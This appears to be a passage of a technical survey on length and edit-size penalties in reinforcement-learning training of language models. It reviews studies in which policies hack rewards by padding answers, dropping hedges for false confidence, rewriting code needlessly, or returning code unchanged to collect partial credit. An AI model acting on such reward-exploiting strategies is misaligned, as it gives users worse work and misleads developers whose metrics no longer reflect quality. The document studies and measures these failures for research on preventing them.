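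The win rates are against the starting model, judged by a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close the output came to a target length, and the policy did about as well as the one trained with the reward model. The judges may favour length too, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight outputs from the starting model was longer than the output after length-only training (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time.

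Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked badly. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, outputs averaged 72 tokens rather than 94, but they won only 44% of comparisons with outputs from ordinary PPO.

Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data only mildly favoured longer answers, which won in 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Balancing the training pairs by length helped on Stack Exchange, where outputs shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced pairs was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than chance.

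### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model with two outputs whose sum predicts the human choice. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output, which had a correlation of −0.03 with length and an accuracy of 69.2% on human preferences, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Among policies with similar average response lengths, both GPT-4 and human raters preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

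The near-zero correlation overstates ODIN's success. ODIN agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one, up from 39.3% for the ordinary model. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The correlation is probably misleading because ODIN measures it across answers to many different prompts, whereas each preference is between two answers to the same prompt.

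In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they retested another published correction on five reward models. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts in a chat benchmark. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

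The direction of the length bias is no longer predictable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school mathematics answers with different amounts of padding. A model based on the older DeBERTa architecture rewarded verbosity, but state-of-the-art models could penalise it. Adding a length penalty to the reward from a model that already penalises verbosity would make the error worse. Recent corrections also address biases other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and *BiasReducer* (2026) includes tests for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

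### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Newer reward models can still make outputs much longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and its answers on one chat benchmark doubled in length. Their remedy, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, leaves the reward model alone and changes how the penalty enters the reward:

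r′ = r / (1 + α · L/m)

Here r is the original reward, L is the output's length, m is the average length in its group, and α is the penalty strength. For chat, r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the answer's score exceeds that of a reference answer.

Li, Lou and colleagues multiply the reward by a length factor because subtracting a penalty would let a poor answer make up for its low quality by being short. With a verifiable reward, a correctness-gated penalty, which applies only to correct answers, prevents this, but a preference score doesn't mark answers as right or wrong. The researchers tried several cut-off scores, but all gave lower rewards than plain GRPO and made answers too short. Multiplication makes the incentive to be short proportional to the reward. At α = 0.33, halving an answer of average length adds about 0.10 to a reward of 0.9, but only about 0.01 to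 a reward of 0.1. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula is the same as a correctness-gated penalty.

The table gives scores and average token counts for some of the results. The last three rows are for a 7B reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards.

| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat), Qwen3-4B | 66.6, 1,139 | 85.8, 2,374 | 85.9, 1,377 |
| AlpacaEval (chat), Qwen3-4B | 40.1, 737 | 33.9, 1,993 | 44.1, 859 |
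| Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 77.2, 1,171 | 90.6, 2,343 | 92.8, 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | 50.2, 778 | 53.5, 1,670 | 55.8, 765 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4, 14,032 | 44.7, 12,540 | 46.9, 8,582 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1, 3,994 | 92.1, 5,006 | 94.0, 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.7, 11,496 | 42.4, 10,956 | 41.6, 7,504 |

The AlpacaEval results for Qwen3-4B are the best evidence that the penalty corrected an error. This benchmark adjusts for the judge's preference for length. Plain GRPO lowered the score by 6.2 points while nearly tripling the length of answers, whereas GR3 raised it by 4.0 points with only slightly longer answers. On Arena-Hard, which has no such adjustment, plain GRPO appeared to work just as well as GR3.

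The chat experiments used an α of only 0.00133, about 1/250 of the value for mathematics and code. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may partly explain this small value. If two answers beat the reference answer by 7 and 8 points on the reward model's scale, their rewards are 0.9991 and 0.9997. Doubling the length of an average answer lowers its reward by about 0.0013, more than twice the difference between those two rewards. So once most answers are far better than the reference, length can determine the advantages even with a tiny α. This would fit the training curves, in which answers first grew longer and then became shorter.

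### Whether GR3 avoids a trade-off

Under this formula, a model can still earn a higher reward by giving a shorter but worse answer. At α = 0.33, halving an answer of average length raises the final reward unless the reward before the length penalty falls by more than about 12%. When Li, Lou and colleagues raised α from 0.33 to 1 on a 1.5B model, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 34.9% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 83.0% on MATH-500. Lowering α from 0.33 to 0.1 made outputs longer without improving accuracy on either benchmark.

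They run a short trial at the start of training and choose the largest α at which an answer with the group's top reward and average length would almost always keep a non-negative advantage. As with subtracted penalties, no value of α can keep the longest answers from getting a negative advantage when most of a group has the top reward. The "no trade-off" result therefore holds at a well-chosen α, and even then the 7B model scored 0.8 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 0.2 lower on another code benchmark than with plain GRPO.

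The loss was much larger in an outside test. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models on open-ended prompts with the same Skywork reward model. On Qwen3-4B, GR3 made outputs 32.9% shorter than training on the reward alone, but kept only 75.5% of the improvement that reward-only training made over the starting model. On GLM-4.7-Flash, it made outputs 33.6% shorter and kept 70.2%. Every GR3 strength they tried on Qwen3-4B lost some of the improvement.

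Their explanation is that preference scores within a group are often close together, so the length factor can turn a good answer's advantage negative. For example, if one answer has a reward of 0.82 and 1,200 tokens, another has 0.80 and 800 tokens, and α is 0.3, the rewards become about 0.60 and 0.65, and training discourages the better answer. When Weng and colleagues applied GR3 to stored rollouts, it reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages with the original scores, but only 0.3% after they converted the scores to 0 or 1. Setting the reversed advantages to zero during training raised the retained improvement from 75.5% to 86.8% at about the same length, so the reversals explain part of the lost improvement.

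Weng and colleagues did not replicate GR3 exactly. They used a different algorithm and did not divide by the standard deviation, which probably explains why they needed an α of 0.3 to shorten the outputs by a third. They were also proposing a rival method, QGLAS, which calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a brevity bonus only to answers whose advantage is already positive. QGLAS kept 102.0% and 98.4% of the average improvement on the two models while shortening outputs by about 32%. The test is good evidence that multiplication alone does not remove the trade-off, but weaker evidence against GR3 as its developers ran it.

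A method that controls length and keeps all of the average improvement can also preserve a fault in the reward. Training GLM-4.7-Flash on the Skywork reward alone raised its scores for difficult chat prompts and creative writing by more than 30 points each, but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 53.0 to 40.1. Training with QGLAS gave an IFBench score of 39.0, so controlling length did not repair the loss.

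### Whether the exploit moves to another feature

If a reward model overvalues several features, suppressing length may lead the policy to exploit another one, though present evidence does not settle whether this happens. The broadest evidence on what policies exploit comes from Dynalize, a method that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 rollouts with their reward scores and looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty at a time, written as a short description. A second model checks every rollout against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled rollouts no longer trigger it.

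The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.39 on a six-point scale for counselling and from 58.9 to 56.0 out of 100 for writing. With Dynalize, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and was 3.84 late in training, while the writing score peaked at 62.1 and was 60.8 late in training. The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, but two other judges found the same pattern for counselling.

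In the writing run, the language model wrote penalties for excessive length at steps 25, 30 and 45. Later penalties covered stories that kept repeating a line from the prompt (step 90), opponents who changed their minds after one short speech (step 95) and fake documents inserted into the text (step 175). The order of the penalties is weak evidence that the exploit moved from length to other features. The language model had been told not to repeat itself, so its list would have become more varied even if every habit had been present from the start. Some later penalties also concerned length, including one for padding at step 180.

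The same habits also spread without any penalties. By the end of counselling training on the reward model alone, over 90% of replies showed at least one habit on Dynalize's list, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two, though these counts miss any habit that the language model did not detect. Baldo and colleagues never trained with a length penalty alone, so their results don't isolate its effect.

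Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 training pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the listed habits. A policy trained on the new reward model again scored higher on that model while its benchmark score fell. They describe the new list of habits as mostly different, although stacked questions and needless restatement appear on both. The new list also includes replies of a single word or fragment, such as "Night." Correcting known faults evidently left others to exploit, but the experiment changed many features at once, so it cannot show the effect of suppressing length alone.

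Lamparth and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and Skywork-Reward-V2 at three strengths of length penalty, including zero, with four runs at each. Between no penalty and the strongest, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor the rate at which the model gave in to users changed measurably. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes.

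Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Reward models tend to score confident text higher, and hedging takes up tokens, so both the reward model's score and the length penalty favour removing hedges. But shortening answers could remove hedges and useful recall even if confidence had no effect on the score. Either explanation fits the small rise in confidence and the 15-point loss of accuracy. Running the same penalty with a reward that doesn't depend on confidence would help to distinguish them.

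Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot, in general, show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues prove that both outcomes can give identical results on those answers, even when the evaluator knows the true reward. To detect a shift, developers have to sample from the trained policy and measure other features as well as quality. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough of these measurements to rule out a shift.

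## Experiments that penalise edit size

The effects of these penalties are easier to isolate in code repair than in chat. A test suite checks the result without favouring long answers, and researchers who insert the bugs themselves know how small a correct repair can be.

### Edits grow when training rewards only correctness

Ke and colleagues first used GRPO without an edit penalty to train two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A repair received a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose during training, but so did the edit cost (the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the buggy program), which eventually exceeded 0.6.

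The fix₁@1 metric measures both accuracy and edit size. It is the share of single attempts that pass the tests and change no more lines than the known repair. On Verilog, training raised the 7B model's Pass@1 from 57.4% to 68.4% but lowered its fix₁@1 from 36.7% to 8.5%. The share of its correct repairs that were this small fell from about 64% to about 12%.

A correctness reward gives the same score to a one-line fix and a complete rewrite, but a rewrite can miss the bug or break parts of the code that worked. One test function was supposed to round halves away from zero, but the buggy version rounded them towards zero. A model trained only on correctness rewrote the whole function and still rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15. A model trained with an edit penalty fixed the bug by changing two lines. Correctness-only training on Python also lowered the 7B model's Pass@1 on Verilog from 57.1%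 to 48.8%.

Larger models over-edit too. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting on their planted bugs, and every one made larger edits than necessary. With an ordinary request to fix the function, the excess edit distance averaged 0.195. Functions in their benchmark average about 110 tokens, so this is at least 21 tokens of unneeded change for a function of that length. Half of the bugs needed only a one-token repair. High accuracy did not require large edits. Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning solved 91.8% of the problems and had an excess distance of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting solved 82.3% and had an excess of 0.30.

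Some of the extra code changed what the functions did. Among 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% rewrote how data moved through the function, and 35% altered its outputs or side effects. One function logged processor use with one record per line, but GPT-5.5's repair made it write a single JSON array. The tests passed, but a program that reads the log line by line would fail. GPT-5.5 also labelled the repairs, and five models that relabelled a sample agreed only moderately on which ones altered outputs or side effects.

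### What an instruction achieves without training

A plain instruction can also reduce edit size, so developers need to measure its effect before crediting a penalty with smaller edits. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their request, the average excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a reduction in all 50 settings. Pass@1 rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

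More specific instructions reduced the excess distance further on Qwen3-14B. It was 0.123 with the ordinary request, 0.074 with the added clause, and 0.024 with an instruction to change at most three lines. The three-line instruction removed about 80% of the excess without lowering Pass@1, which was 79.3% compared with 79.0% for the ordinary request.

Instructing a model to make minimal changes is less reliable elsewhere. When Ke and colleagues gave GPT-4 this instruction on Verilog, its fix₁@1 rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but its Pass@1 fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. The instruction barely changed either measure for the untrained 3B and 7B models. Training may therefore be most useful for small models that do not follow such instructions well.

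### How EA-GRPO works

Ke and colleagues' method, Edit-Aware GRPO (EA-GRPO), has the policy write eight repairs for each buggy program and scores them in four steps.

1. Find the share of the eight that pass the tests. If it is below a threshold α, give each passing repair 1 and each failure 0, and skip the remaining steps.
2. Otherwise, calculate the edit cost of each passing repair.
3. Subtract the mean edit cost of the passing repairs, divide by their standard deviation, and apply the logistic function σ. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for larger edits.
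4. Give each passing repair 1 minus β times this result, and give each failure 0.

This reward adapts Arora and Zanette's length penalty by replacing length with edit cost and adding the accuracy threshold. As with that penalty, a β below 1 ensures that any passing repair earns a higher reward than any failure. The calculation compares the repair only with the buggy program, so developers do not need to know the smallest correct repair.

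Suppose a program has 20 lines and all eight repairs pass. Four repairs change one line and four change five, so their edit costs are 0.05 and 0.25, which standardise to −1 and +1. With β = 0.05, the rewards are about 0.987 and 0.963. GRPO normalises these to advantages of +1 and −1, and the advantages would be the same at any other β.

If one of the five-line repairs fails instead, the gap in advantage between small and large passing repairs falls from 2 to about 0.07. Raising β to 0.25 widens it to about 0.39. Ke and colleagues' main Python run on the 7B model used α = 0.8, so the penalty applied only when at least seven of the eight repairs passed. β therefore had an effect only in groups with exactly one failure.

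The pressure towards smaller edits also has a lower limit, unlike the pressure from a length penalty. The buggy programs fail their tests, so a repair that changes nothing earns 0.

### What EA-GRPO changed

Ke and colleagues compared EA-GRPO with ordinary GRPO using the same data, number of steps and other settings. Each cell in the table gives Pass@1 followed by fix₁@1.

| Model and language | Starting model | GRPO, correctness only | EA-GRPO |
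|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3%, 60.7% | 89.8%, 47.4% | 91.2%, 81.6% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4%, 36.7% | 68.4%, 8.5% | 68.7%, 68.1% |
| 3B, Python | 53.8%, 33.7% | 80.5%, 34.3% | 79.1%, 68.0% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9%, 34.1% | 47.9%, 18.6% | 52.6%, 37.4% |

The penalty made far more repairs minimal, and Pass@1 either rose or stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary GRPO's. This is good evidence that the penalty itself caused the smaller edits. On Verilog, almost all of the 7B model's correct repairs were minimal, but this result probably overstates what to expect elsewhere, because the training and test programs came from the same dataset and language models inserted the bugs in both.

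Smaller edits also made generation faster when the system drafted tokens by copying them from the buggy program, because more of the copied tokens matched the output. On Verilog, the 7B model generated 24.3 tokens per second before training, 28.2 after EA-GRPO and 15.9 after ordinary GRPO.

The penalty may have reduced variety in the 3B model's Python repairs. Given ten attempts at each problem, the model solved 81.1% after EA-GRPO, compared with 88.4% after ordinary GRPO and 86.5% before any training. That 81.1% was only two points above its single-attempt score, so it was mostly repeating the same successes and failures. Favouring the smallest edit could cause this, since a model that keeps editing the same wrong line gains nothing from more attempts. But in the other three runs, EA-GRPO solved at least as many problems in ten attempts as ordinary GRPO, except for a negligible 0.1-point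 drop for the 7B model on Verilog. The 3B model did better on Verilog with EA-GRPO (69.9% against 65.4%).

Ke and colleagues also varied the threshold and the penalty strength for the 7B model on Python.

| Threshold α | Strength β | Pass@1 | fix₁@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.1% | 80.3% |

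At a threshold of 0.8, raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered Pass@1 by 2.4 points. It also lowered fix₁@1, because that metric counts only correct repairs. The run with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 ended with a lower Pass@1 than the starting model's 86.3%. In that run, the penalty applied to groups with up to four failures, where β affects the advantages.

Ke and colleagues warn that a low threshold makes the model neglect correctness. Their results do not support this when the penalty is weak, since removing the threshold at β = 0.05 lowered Pass@1 by only half a point. Most of the benefit seems to come from a mild correctness-gated penalty, and the threshold seems to act as a safeguard when the penalty is stronger.

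### Supervised training, preferences and reinforcement learning

Models can also be trained to make small edits without a reward penalty. Zhu and colleagues compared four training methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using about 4,100 programs with one to ten planted bugs each. They tested each trained model on the 14 types of bug used in training and on 20 new types.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the known repairs. In a variant, the model wrote eight repairs for each program and was trained on the three smallest that passed. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model, trained the model to prefer the smallest passing repair to the largest. The reinforcement-learning method resembled GRPO, with 16 rollouts per program and a reward based on tests and edit distance. The table gives Pass@1 and excess edit distance for both kinds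 of bug, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming. The starting model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench.

| Training | Bug types seen in training | New bug types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate known repairs | 93.2%, 0.002 | 45.8%, −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate own smallest repairs | 78.2%, 0.100 | 78.0%, 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2%, 0.021 | 78.7%, 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2%, 0.046 | 78.2%, 0.050 | 33.2% |

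Imitating the known repairs taught the model to reverse familiar kinds of damage, but it failed on most new kinds and lost almost half of its general programming accuracy. Reinforcement learning transferred best. It was about as accurate as DPO on new bugs, with roughly half the excess distance. It kept this advantage with eight rollouts, the same number of candidates that the other methods used.

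Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one bug per program and included the untrained model. Reinforcement learning reduced excess distance from 0.089 to 0.024, while Pass@1 went from 74.5% to 75.3%. DPO reduced excess distance more, to 0.013, but its Pass@1 fell to 64.0%.

Supervised training does not always fail this badly. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues trained on 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs, and gave extra weight to the tokens that the correction left unchanged. They also ordered the examples from small edits to large ones and trained on the prompt as well as the answer. Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the full method improved Pass@1 on Java repair benchmarks by up to 65.6% and reduced average edit distance by up to 32.6%, both in relative terms. The collapse in Zhu and colleagues' experiment may therefore be partly due to their narrow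 set of artificial bugs.

### When a correct repair scores below a failure

Zhu and colleagues' reward is not gated like EA-GRPO's. A passing repair earns

r = 0.1 − e

where e is the excess edit distance, and a failed repair earns −0.2. A passing repair of the same size as the known one earns 0.1. At an excess of 0.3 it earns −0.2, the same as a failure, and at 0.5 it earns −0.4. A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores below a program that does not work. GPT-5.5's average passing repair, with its excess of 0.30, would be almost exactly at the break-even point.

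The reward can also favour a small patch that might fail over a larger one that always works. If a patch with no excess works with probability p, its average reward is 0.3p − 0.2. A larger patch that always works but has excess e earns 0.1 − e. The small patch therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is greater than 1 − e/0.3, which is 50% when e is 0.15.

Training with the full reward did not reduce accuracy, although the reward allows it. On new bug types, the model had a Pass@1 of 78.2% and an excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 for the same model trained for correctness alone. Planted bugs probably made this easier, because every program had a small correct repair and learning to make small edits also led the model towards correct ones. The formula also subtracts the size of the known repair, so necessary edits are not penalised. Developers who train on bugs without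 known repairs cannot make that correction, and the same break-even point could then discourage large repairs that the program needs.

A version that Zhu and colleagues label "edit only" reached 77.5% Pass@1 with an excess of 0.070. If the reward had ignored the tests, the best strategy would have been to return the program unchanged, which always fails them. The result makes more sense if failures still earned −0.2 and only the 0.1 bonus for passing was missing. The result is therefore weak evidence that an edit penalty can replace a correctness reward.

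*BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises patches in proportion to their size, but caps the penalty for large ones. The penalty is part of the scores used to train a reward model for repairs to whole repositories. The trained policy resolved 40.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 17.8% for the starting model. The main comparisons do not isolate the size penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

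### Evidence from outside the reward

Cognitive complexity, a score for how much branching and nesting code contains, is a better check than edit distance because it was not part of Zhu and colleagues' final reward. On new bug types, repairs added an average of 0.677 points of complexity after correctness-only training and 0.185 after training with the final reward, so the smaller patches were also simpler. When the researchers added a complexity penalty to the reward, average added complexity rose to 0.769 points and excess edit distance rose to 0.151.

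The evidence that training makes patches easier to review is still indirect. Developers judged patches with lower excess distance easier to review, but they compared pairs of patches, not the models' output before and after training. Added complexity agreed with the developers' preferences in only 72.7% of the cases that could be compared.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their Python-trained models on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, using only bugs whose fixes stayed within one method. The 4B model's pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0% and its excess distance from 0.114 to 0.060. The 14B model's pass rate fell from 14.9% to 14.5% and its excess distance from 0.105 to 0.074. The preference for small edits thus carried over to another language and to bugs written by people. But the models repaired so few bugs that the test provides little evidence about harder bugs, or about whether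 a coding agent's extra edits in a real repository are needed.

### Rewarding similarity to the original code

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) study requested changes as well as bug fixes. They took functions from merged pull requests in Rust projects and had five models write their own versions of the code as it stood before each change. Each model then tried to make the developer's change to every version. The four open-weight models edited other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant.

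The researchers trained Olmo3 7B, which had made the largest edits, with GRPO on 355 tasks. Another model had written the original code for all of them. The reward was a similarity score multiplied by a test score:

r = 1/(1 + 0.33 · D/D₀) × (0.2b + 0.4p + 0.4q)

Here D is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1), and D₀ is the same quantity for the developer's edit. In the test score, b is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise, p is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and q is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. The similarity score has the same form as GR3's length factor.

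Edits became roughly half as large on average across all tasks. The share of edits that passed every test rose on code written by four of the five models, for example from 16.9% to 19.1% on Qwen3.5's code and from 12.4% to 20.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5's. On Olmo3 7B's own code, the share fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. A prompt with ten detailed rules for minimal editing did not consistently reduce edit size, and it lowered the pass rate on Qwen3.5's code to 12.3%.

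Making smaller edits helped in some cases. One task required adding a single case to a list of processor types. The trained model added only that case, while the original model also invented a type definition with invalid syntax, so the program didn't compile. But Zhong and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a reward based only on tests, so some or all of the higher pass rates could come from ordinary reinforcement learning on test results.

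### Outputs that change nothing

The trained model returned the code unchanged on 19.94% of tasks. None of these outputs completed the task, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks where the existing code failed at least one test of the new behaviour.

The reward can make it worthwhile to leave the function unchanged. An unchanged function has a similarity score close to 1 unless the developer's edit was tiny. If it compiles and still passes its old tests, it earns about 0.6 (0.2 + 0.4). A fully correct edit of the developer's size earns 0.75, but a correct edit with twice the developer's D earns about 0.6, the same as no edit. Because D multiplies characters by lines, an edit only about 42% larger than the developer's in both characters and lines has twice the D.

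A model that often fails can earn more reward by leaving the function unchanged. If a failed attempt does not compile and earns 0, an edit as large as the developer's must succeed about 80% of the time to match an unchanged function that earns 0.6. Before training, Olmo3 7B passed every test on only about 16% of tasks. The rest of the pull request may have altered the code around the function, so unchanged code does not always compile, and only about a third of the unchanged outputs did. But the model cannot run the compiler before it answers, and it may have learned to leave the function unchanged whenever a task looked difficult.

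The average share of tests passed can hide the problem, because making no edits can score higher than attempting the task, even though it can never complete it. On the Qwen3.5 tasks where the trained model changed nothing, its outputs passed 14.5% of the tests on average, compared with 12.0% for the original model's attempts.

When the trained model did edit, it also left some requested changes undone. In one pull request, a developer had renamed an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`, and the function had to use the new name. The original model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old name and introduced an unrelated error elsewhere in the function. Zhong and colleagues found that the trained model often failed to make such renames, apparently because the requested change was so minor. A small diff does not help here because the user asked for every occurrence to change.

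Bug-repair rewards like EA-GRPO's don't encourage inaction, because the unchanged program fails and gets no partial credit. Inaction is harder to discourage in grammar correction, because some sentences need no correction. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gives a reward of 4.0 for leaving a correct sentence alone and −0.05 for leaving a faulty one alone. An edit that fails to correct a faulty sentence earns 0.1, slightly more than making no edit.

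*CSRP* (2026), which concerns Chinese text, gives a reward of 2 for preserving a correct sentence and −3 for returning a faulty one unchanged. For partial corrections, it multiplies the improvement by an efficiency ratio, which is the reduction in distance from the correct sentence divided by the size of the edit. Suppose a sentence is four edits from the correct version. Fixing two errors and changing nothing else earns 4.5. Fixing three errors but adding one needless change also leaves the sentence two edits from correct, but earns only 3.25. The rewards of 2 and −3 require training data that shows which sentences are already correct. A reward for code changes could similarly withhold partial credit from unchanged code whenever the request requires a change.

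### Comparing only the tasks that both models solve

Unchanged outputs lower the average edit size without making any successful edit smaller. Counting only successful edits does not fully solve this problem, because the original and trained models may succeed on different tasks. Suppose the original model solves one task by changing 4 lines and another by changing 22, for an average of 13. The trained model solves only the first task, also by changing 4 lines. Its average successful edit is 9 lines smaller, even though its edit on the task both models solved is the same size.

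Comparing the models only on tasks that both solve removes this effect. In the example, both averages are then 4. If the trained model had solved the easier task with 2 lines, the comparison would show a real reduction. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison for Olmo3 7B. The table gives the average number of changed characters before and after training.

| Author of the original code | All tasks | Tasks that both models solve |
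|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 413 → 233 | 93 → 74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 414 → 201 | 157 → 106 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 376 → 221 | 94 → 96 |
| Olmo3 7B | 291 → 166 | 106 → 58 |

On shared successes, edits shrank by about 20% for Qwen3.5's code and 33% for GPT-OSS's, but did not shrink for Olmo3.1's. The last row's shared figures cover at most ten tasks. Training did make the model's edits somewhat smaller, but by much less than the halving across all tasks suggests. Zhong and colleagues' main results look more favourable because they rescale edit sizes on each task by the smallest and largest edits that any of seven model versions made. By that measure, edits on shared successes shrank for every author's code, including Olmo3.1's.

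Shared successes are mostly easy tasks. On Qwen3.5's code, the original model changed an average of 93 characters on them, compared with 413 across all tasks. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about large changes. It also leaves out every task that the trained model stopped attempting, so it needs to be read alongside the pass rates. Ke and colleagues' fix₁@1 counts every attempt and gives credit only for repairs that are both correct and small, so a model cannot raise its score by doing nothing. However, the measure works only when researchers know how small a correct repair can be.

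## Experiments with reference penalties under exploitable rewards

To test whether a reference penalty prevents reward hacking, researchers need a second, more trusted reward that the policy never trains on. If the training reward rises while the trusted one falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the training reward.

### A gold-standard reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They then trained policies against these other models with PPO and used the gold model to check the results. As training raised a policy's score from the model it was trained against, its gold score rose at first and then fell.

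They fitted the gain in gold score with the formula

d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Beyond that point, further drift makes the outputs worse by the gold model's standard.

Those runs had no reference penalty. When the researchers added one at several strengths, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping training earlier. At the same divergence, the penalised policies scored higher on the learned reward model but not on the gold model, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

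Stopping early can still be valuable, but a developer has to know where the peak is. A penalty may stop the policy before the peak, losing possible improvement, or be too weak to keep the policy from passing it. Outside an experiment like this, the developer has no gold model to check which has happened.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings. Like GRPO, PPO clips its updates, which indirectly slows drift from the starting model. In their experiments, this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

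They also found that divergence is a poor way to compare training methods. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for n = 64. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to improve the gold score, and also diverged far more before the score began to fall, so a divergence that is safe under one method may be harmful under another.

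### A hundredfold range of penalty strengths

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design with newer models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used the fine-tuned models as judges in GRPO training. Most policies trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning first eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but their gold scores fell.

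To test whether a reference penalty would reduce reward hacking, they trained Llama-3.1-8B against their largest non-reasoning judge with penalty strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs ended in similar hacking. The sweep covers only one policy and one judge, and a penalty above 0.1 might have prevented the hacking by preventing most of the learning.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. It maintains the incentive to raise the judge's score even when every answer in a group scores close to 9, and the penalty has to compete with that incentive.

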